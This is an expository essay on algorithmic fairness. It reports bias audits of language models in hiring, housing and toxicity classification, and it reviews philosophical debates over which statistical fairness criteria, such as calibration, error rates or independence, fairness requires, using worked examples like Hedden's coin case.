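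Pushing Gemma-2-2B's representations along the expertise direction raised the share of applicants the model would hire for an IT job from 50% to 75%, and pushing the other way cut it to 25%. This shows how a hidden bias could cause a gap, but it doesn't establish that one does, because the artificial push may be much larger than any natural difference between groups. The evidence on race and gender is also unclear, because the paper's text describes differences in expertise scores between racial groups while a chart caption reports no significant differences by race or gender.

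A model that looks fair in one test may also show bias in another. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports that adding realistic details to a hiring prompt, such as a description of the company's culture, produced race and gender biases of up to 12% in models that had looked fair in simpler tests. An auditor can find such biases by testing outputs, but only if the prompts resemble the ones employers use.

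### Gaps in prompted classifiers

Prompted models show gaps when they classify people, whatever their internal bias. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) inserted different first names into the same 270 biographies for each occupation. Llama-3.1-8B recognized pastors more often when they had masculine names, and dietitians more often when they had feminine names.

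*Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) prompted Llama-3.1 with the original biographies. The model classified 76% of women and 69% of men correctly. Its overall TPR gap was 6.1 points, but the root mean square of the gaps for individual occupations was 28.5, because gaps favoring men and gaps favoring women partly cancel in the overall figure. Prefix prompting, a debiasing method, raised accuracy from 72.4% to 73.7% but widened the overall gap to 7.3 points. With the same method, Llama-3.2 had a smaller overall gap than Llama-3.1 (5.4 points against 7.3) but a larger root mean square (30.9 against 28.9), so which model looks fairer depends on the measure used.

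Lee and colleagues found similar disagreements in their housing audit. They compared how well Llama models with 17 and 70 billion parameters predicted clients' housing levels, with and without a summary of outreach workers' case notes in the prompt. For each race and gender, they measured how much the selection rate and TPR for each level differed from the overall rates.

| Model | Accuracy | Largest selection-rate deviation | Average TPR deviation | Largest TPR deviation |
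|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17B, prompted | 33% | 9.4 points | 2.8 points | 8.8 points |
| 17B, prompted, with summaries | 47% | 7.4 points | 4.4 points | 12.5 points |
| 70B, prompted | 23% | 7.9 points | 1.2 points | 11.2 points |
| 70B, prompted, with summaries | 31% | 9.2 points | 3.9 points | 10.9 points |
| 70B, fine-tuned | 70% | 11.0 points | 7.1 points | 20.9 points |
| 70B, fine-tuned, with summaries | 69% | 8.1 points | 2.1 points | 9.7 points |
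| Random forest | 61% | 14.7 points | 7.1 points | 17.4 points |

Adding summaries to the smaller model's prompt brought selection rates closer together but pushed TPRs further apart. In the larger prompted model, the average TPR deviation tripled while the largest deviation fell slightly. All three measures improved only in the fine-tuned model, where accuracy fell by less than 2 points. The test set is too small to show that any of these changes would recur.

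The model with the lowest average TPR deviation was right 23% of the time, while picking one of the four levels at random would give 25%. A model that ignores its input treats every group alike. In the toxicity data used by *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026), OPT-66B, an older model, had a selection gap of only 0.2 points between comments that mentioned Black people and comments that mentioned white people. It probably labeled almost every comment toxic, since its accuracy was 29.5% and 29.4% of the comments were toxic.

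Differences and ratios can also conflict for prompted models, as they did for face recognition. *FairLens* (2026) tested models that make decisions about people from images and text. In healthcare, InternVL3 gave adverse outcomes to Black people nine times as often as to Asian people, but the gap was only 0.8 points. LLaMA-3.2-Vision, also in healthcare, had a gender gap of 11.8 points but a ratio of only 1.3.

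## Arguments over which criterion fairness requires

When base rates differ, an evaluator has to give up at least one criterion, and mathematics doesn't determine which one. Philosophers often test a criterion by looking for a procedure that is clearly fair but violates it. If such a procedure exists, fairness does not require the criterion.

### People, coins and rooms

The best-known test of this kind comes from *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021). Each person in a population receives a coin at random and goes at random to room A or room B. The coins differ in their chance of landing heads, and each is labeled with its true chance. The predictor uses the number on the label as the person's score, and predicts that the coin will land heads if the score is above 0.5.

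In room A, 12 people have coins labeled 0.75 and 8 have coins labeled 0.125. In room B, 10 people have coins labeled 0.6 and 10 have coins labeled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, the results are as follows.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads, got heads | 9 | 6 |
| Predicted heads, got tails | 3 | 4 |
| Predicted tails, got heads | 1 | 4 |
| Predicted tails, got tails | 7 | 6 |
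| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| Selection rate | 60% | 50% |
| TPR | 90% | 60% |
| FPR | 30% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |
| Negative predictive value | 87.5% | 60% |
| Average score of people who got heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who got tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Hedden lists eleven criteria, and the predictor violates ten of them, including equal selection rates, equal error rates and equal precision. It satisfies only calibration by group, since a score of 0.75 would mean a 75% chance of heads in either room. The gaps arise because the coins in room A are easier to predict, which is the problem of infra-marginality. Unequal base rates can't be the cause, because half of each room gets heads.

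The argument runs as follows:

1. The predictor is perfectly fair to the people in both rooms.
2. It violates ten of the criteria.
3. A perfectly fair predictor satisfies every criterion that fairness requires.
4. So fairness does not require any of the ten.

Hedden uses "fair" to mean that nobody is treated worse because of their group. The first premise is plausible in that sense, because the predictor doesn't use the room, the labels have nothing to do with it, and no rival could be expected to predict better. Hedden argues that even if we attached prizes and penalties to the predictions, nobody would be treated differently because of their room. This is a reply to the possible objection that a prediction can't be unfair until someone acts on it.

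Hedden thinks calibration may be necessary for fairness, because without it the same score would be different evidence in each room, but he doesn't think it is sufficient. He also accepts that a gap in error rates can be evidence of unfairness, for example because the model relies on a proxy for race. *Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) argues against equal FPR in particular, and points out that talk of a trade-off between equal FPR and calibration assumes that both capture something important.

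### Objections to the coin case

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, accept the argument for coins but not for most predictions about people. Tossing a coin many times shows its chance of heads, but a court can't release the same defendant a thousand times, so it has to rely on what similar defendants did. Viganò and colleagues think relying on others' behavior conflicts with a person's claim to be treated as an individual. Other considerations can outweigh that claim, but the prediction may then have to meet extra conditions, such as equal error rates. On this view, the coin case shows only that fairness doesn't require equal error rates for every kind of prediction.

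This leaves open whether fairness ever does require them. It also has trouble with a second version of Hedden's case, without coins, in which real borrowers are randomly assigned to two rooms and a calibrated model predicts whether they will default. The model may well have learned from other people's data, and its error rates may differ between the rooms, but it is hard to see how anyone is disadvantaged by their room.

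A stronger objection is that chance can't explain the gaps between real groups as it can the gaps between rooms. If thousands of people went to two rooms at random, the rooms would contain nearly the same mix of risks and the gaps would almost vanish, so large, lasting gaps between racial groups must have another explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes two views that start from this difference. Grant argues that disadvantaged people who would repay a loan often lack the features that would prove it, such as an address in a rich neighborhood. Lazar and Stone call a model unfair when it predicts worse for a disadvantaged group and its developers could fix this without an unreasonable loss of accuracy for advantaged groups.

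Suppose instead that someone labeled room B's coins carelessly. Half of the coins labeled 0.6 really have a 0.9 chance of heads and half have 0.3, while half of those labeled 0.4 have a 0.7 chance and half have 0.1. The scores are still calibrated, and the table stays the same. But accurate labels would raise room B's TPR from 60% to 80% and cut its FPR from 40% to 20%, so people in room B have a legitimate complaint. Hedden can accept this, because he claims only that unequal error rates don't always involve unfairness. But an auditor who sees only the table can't tell whether the coins were labeled carelessly.

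### Whether calibration gives scores one meaning

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, disputes the usual reason for giving calibration a special status, which is that calibrated scores "mean the same thing" for everyone. Each person belongs to many groups, and a score can match the risk in some of them but not in others.

In one of Hu's examples, three sets of 80 drivers all receive the same risk score, and the numbers who later have an accident are as follows.

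| | Accidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 2 of 80 | 2.5% |
| Young, bad credit | 4 of 80 | 5% |
| Old, bad credit | 3 of 80 | 3.75% |

Six of the 160 young drivers (also 3.75%) have an accident, so the score means the same for young and old drivers. But among drivers with bad credit, it means a higher risk for the young ones. Statistics alone can't determine which comparison gives the true meaning of one young driver's score, a difficulty philosophers call the reference class problem. Only a perfect predictor could be calibrated for every possible group, because the people any other predictor gets wrong are themselves a group.

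Hu's argument is strong against the claim that calibration by race guarantees the accuracy of an individual defendant's score. It is weaker against auditors who use calibration by race to check whether a tool systematically overstates the risk of Black defendants. Hu acknowledges that people who use calibration as a diagnostic in this way may not be persuaded. The argument doesn't favor error rates either, since Hu finds the same mistake in other attempts to infer fairness for individuals from group statistics.

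### Belief and action

Hellman (2020) argued in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that the two sides of the COMPAS dispute were measuring different things. Equal precision concerns what to believe about a person with a given score, while error rates concern what to do, which also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. For example, a doctor may recommend rabies shots for a baby after a bat gets into the house, even though the baby almost certainly doesn't have rabies, because untreated rabies is fatal. A juror who is 75% sure that a man threw a punch should acquit him of a crime but find him liable in a civil case.

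Hellman concludes that unequal precision is not in itself a sign of unfair treatment. If an exam measures women's knowledge more accurately than men's, we can't say whether it is unfair to men until we know whether its mistakes raise or lower their grades. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, similarly argues that in ordinary hiring we don't think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias.

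Calibration matters to fair action as well as fair belief when people act on a fixed cut-off. If the same score means a higher risk for men than for women, judges who apply one cut-off to both hold women to a stricter standard.

Hellman recommends comparing groups by the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. Airport security accepts many false alarms to avoid missing one terrorist, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting an innocent person. A court that applied the airport's standard to Black defendants and the usual standard to white defendants would discriminate, and the two groups' ratios would differ.

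The ratios can also differ when the standard is the same. In the coin case, the cut-off is 0.5 in both rooms, but the ratio is 3 in room A and 1 in room B. Hellman recognizes this limit, so the coin case doesn't refute her view. She treats an unequal ratio as a reason to check the data and to look for past injustice behind the difference in base rates. Her preferred remedy is a more accurate model, which may need to use race to set the weights of other features. For example, unstable housing might predict reoffending better for white defendants than for Black defendants. She argues that US law restricts this use of race less than many developers assume.

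### The same mistakes in detention and lending

Hellman illustrates the dispute with two invented groups of 100 people, the Greens and the Blues.

| | Greens | Blues |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 60 | 16 |
| False positives | 20 | 5 |
| False negatives | 6 | 22 |
| True negatives | 14 | 57 |
| Precision | 75% | 76% |
| FPR | 59% | 8% |
| False negative rate | 9% | 58% |

If a positive prediction means detention, the Greens have the stronger complaint, because 20 of the 34 Greens who would not reoffend are detained, compared with five of the 62 Blues. If the same numbers describe loans and a positive prediction means approval, 22 of the 38 Blues who would repay are turned away, compared with six of the 66 Greens, so the stronger complaint belongs to the Blues.

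Precision is almost equal in both cases, so it doesn't show who bears the mistakes. Error rates do, but nobody can use them to judge a risk tool fair without knowing what its predictions lead to. Even within criminal justice, as with COMPAS, a different group can bear the mistakes if a high-risk label brings help instead of jail. Mayson (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, argues that courts should respond to risk with support rather than restraint whenever possible.

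Mistakes also harm some people who don't appear in the table. When judges release Blues who reoffend, the victims suffer. The 20 Greens who default on their loans cost the bank money and damage their own credit.

### What the labels record

Another approach is to choose a criterion by asking what the labels record. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2019), in *Fair Equality of Chances for Prediction-based Decisions*, propose that people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects, regardless of traits such as race. If being qualified justifies an interview, this principle requires separation, meaning that qualified applicants have the same chance in every group, and so do unqualified ones. If the difference in qualifications is an injustice that the employer shouldn't pass on, it doesn't justify unequal outcomes, and the principle requires independence,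 meaning that all applicants have the same chance.

Someone who trusts the labels must still choose between separation and sufficiency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that both sides of the COMPAS dispute can appeal to the principle of treating like cases alike. Under separation, people are alike if they have the same outcome, and under sufficiency, they are alike if they have the same score.

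Distrusting the labels isn't enough reason to require independence, because the right response depends on what is wrong with them. Hellman distinguishes false labels from true ones that reflect an earlier wrong. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), Oklahoma defended a higher drinking age for men by citing arrests for drunk driving. Justice Brennan suspected that police arrested reckless young men but escorted reckless young women home. If so, the labels were false, and the remedy is better data. By contrast, suppose people who suffered abuse as children really are more likely to reoffend. A parole board that keeps them in prison longer for this reason makes no factual error that better data could correct, but it adds to the injustice they have already suffered.

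The argument for independence is strongest in cases like the second, but even there it requires that past injustice explain the whole difference in base rates, that equal selection rates not harm the group, and that this decision be the right place to correct the injustice.

Hedden challenges the last of these. He thinks a city that wants less traffic and less inequality would do better to charge everyone the same to drive downtown and cut taxes for low earners than to design a complicated charge that tries to do both. Likewise, a society could keep its predictions accurate and reduce inequality through other policies. But he admits those policies may be politically impossible, and there is sometimes good reason to modify even a fair algorithm. This matters in hiring, because an employer can decide whom to interview but can't reform the local schools.

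### Judging decisions by their consequences

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that none of these criteria should constrain decisions. In their view, a decision maker should estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, weigh the costs and benefits, and choose the cut-off that does the most good. Any criterion that forces a different cut-off then does harm by definition, sometimes to the group it is meant to protect. In *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, a notice of two talks, Goel says that calibration is generally desirable but does little to guarantee equitable decisions, and that it is often preferable to treat similarly risky people similarly.

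Patty and Penn (2023) support part of this view in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*. They show that statistical criteria are in theory disconnected from fairness defined by people's welfare. But they identify conditions under which equal error rates are equivalent to envy-freeness, which roughly means that nobody would rather be in someone else's position. Someone who cares only about welfare may therefore still have reason to look at error rates.

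Concern for consequences doesn't always support treating similarly risky people similarly. Suppose releasing someone who reoffends does three times as much harm as detaining someone who would not. Detention then does less harm than release if

3 × risk > 1 × (1 − risk),

which means a risk above 25%. If detention does twice as much harm to poor defendants, because they lose jobs and have no savings, the 1 becomes a 2 and their cut-off rises to 40%. Long accepts this implication, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and would set different thresholds for groups that bear different costs. A judge could instead ask about each defendant's job and savings, which would take account of the difference without using race.

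Scholars also disagree about whose consequences count. Hellman discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Aziz Huq to ask whether a risk tool does more good than harm to a racial minority as a whole, including people who avoid becoming victims of crime. Hellman thinks the relevant comparison is between the Black and white people whom the tool scores. The two approaches address different questions. Huq's test is a good way for a legislature to decide whether to use the tool at all, but it does little to justify the tool to a defendant who is wrongly jailed because of it, even if the defendant's neighbors benefit.

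The consequentialist view also depends on the labels, since courts that use a cut-off chosen from biased arrest data will detain too many people from the group that police arrest more readily.

### Attempts to reconcile the criteria

Some philosophers have tried to replace the conflicting criteria with better ones. Eva proposes "base rate tracking", under which each group's average score should reflect its base rate. The coin predictor passes this test, since the average score is 0.5 in both rooms. A predictor that swapped the 0.6 and 0.4 labels in room B would also pass, although it would be wrong more often than right there. Base rate tracking also conflicts with separation. The proof by Kleinberg and colleagues uses calibration only to show that each group's average score equals its base rate, so any criterion that guarantees this equality leads to the same result.

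Beigang (2023), in *Causal models and algorithmic fairness*, keeps equalized odds and predictive parity but applies them only to people who match on other characteristics. The CV filter in the worked example had a 30-point precision gap between groups. Suppose an auditor selects 500 applicants from each group with matching education and experience, and 100 in each set are qualified. If the filter still passes 80% of the qualified and 20% of the unqualified, it passes 80 qualified and 80 unqualified people from each set. Precision is then 50% in both sets, so the filter meets both criteria among the matched applicants.

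Matching removes the conflict by removing the difference in base rates, but the recruiter still interviews the original applicants, of whom 80% in group A and 50% in group B are qualified. Matching also assumes that we can separate group membership from everything that goes with it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argue that this may be impossible. If society steers men toward mathematics and women away from it, a math degree is partly what distinguishes the sexes, and comparing only men and women with math degrees would hide that.

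*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* takes another causal approach, breaking measures of predictive parity down by cause. An employer could use this kind of analysis to see how much of a gap comes from a degree requirement, for example, but someone would still have to decide whether the requirement is acceptable.

### Advice for one employer

The CV filter passes 500 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 320 of 1,000 in group B. Its error rates are the same for both groups, but half of group A is qualified and only a fifth of group B is. People on different sides of this debate would give the filter's owner quite different advice.

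Someone who follows Hedden would object that a pass means an 80% chance of being qualified in group A and 50% in group B, and would want the employer to show recruiters calibrated scores instead. If the CVs don't contain enough information for that, the scores would have to take group into account, which Hedden would be inclined to accept. Someone who follows Hellman would see no warning sign, because the false positive and false negative rates are both 20% in each group, so their ratio is 1. There would also be no conflict under Beigang's approach, provided the matched applicants looked like those above.

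Someone who thinks past injustice explains the whole difference in qualifications would lower group B's threshold until the selection rates were equal. The usual worry that this would harm the group is weaker here than in lending, because an unsuccessful interview hurts an applicant far less than a default hurts a borrower.

Suppose the employer knows only each person's group and whether they passed. A strict consequentialist would first ask how many wasted interviews it is worth to find one qualified applicant.

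| Value of a qualified applicant | Whom to interview | Selection rate, group A | Selection rate, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 1 | Only group A's passes | 50% | 0% |
| 1 to 4 | Everyone who passes | 50% | 32% |
| 4 to 16 | Everyone who passes, and group A's rejects | 100% | 32% |
| Above 16 | Everyone | 100% | 100% |

In the third row, the employer interviews every applicant from group A but still turns away 40 qualified people from group B, because only 6% of group B's rejects are qualified, compared with 20% of group A's. Corbett-Davies and Goel could reply that the employer should collect better information about the 680 rejects from group B, and should count the benefits of a diverse workforce as well as the cost of interviews. An employer that followed the table would also be choosing people by group, which could expose it to a discrimination claim.
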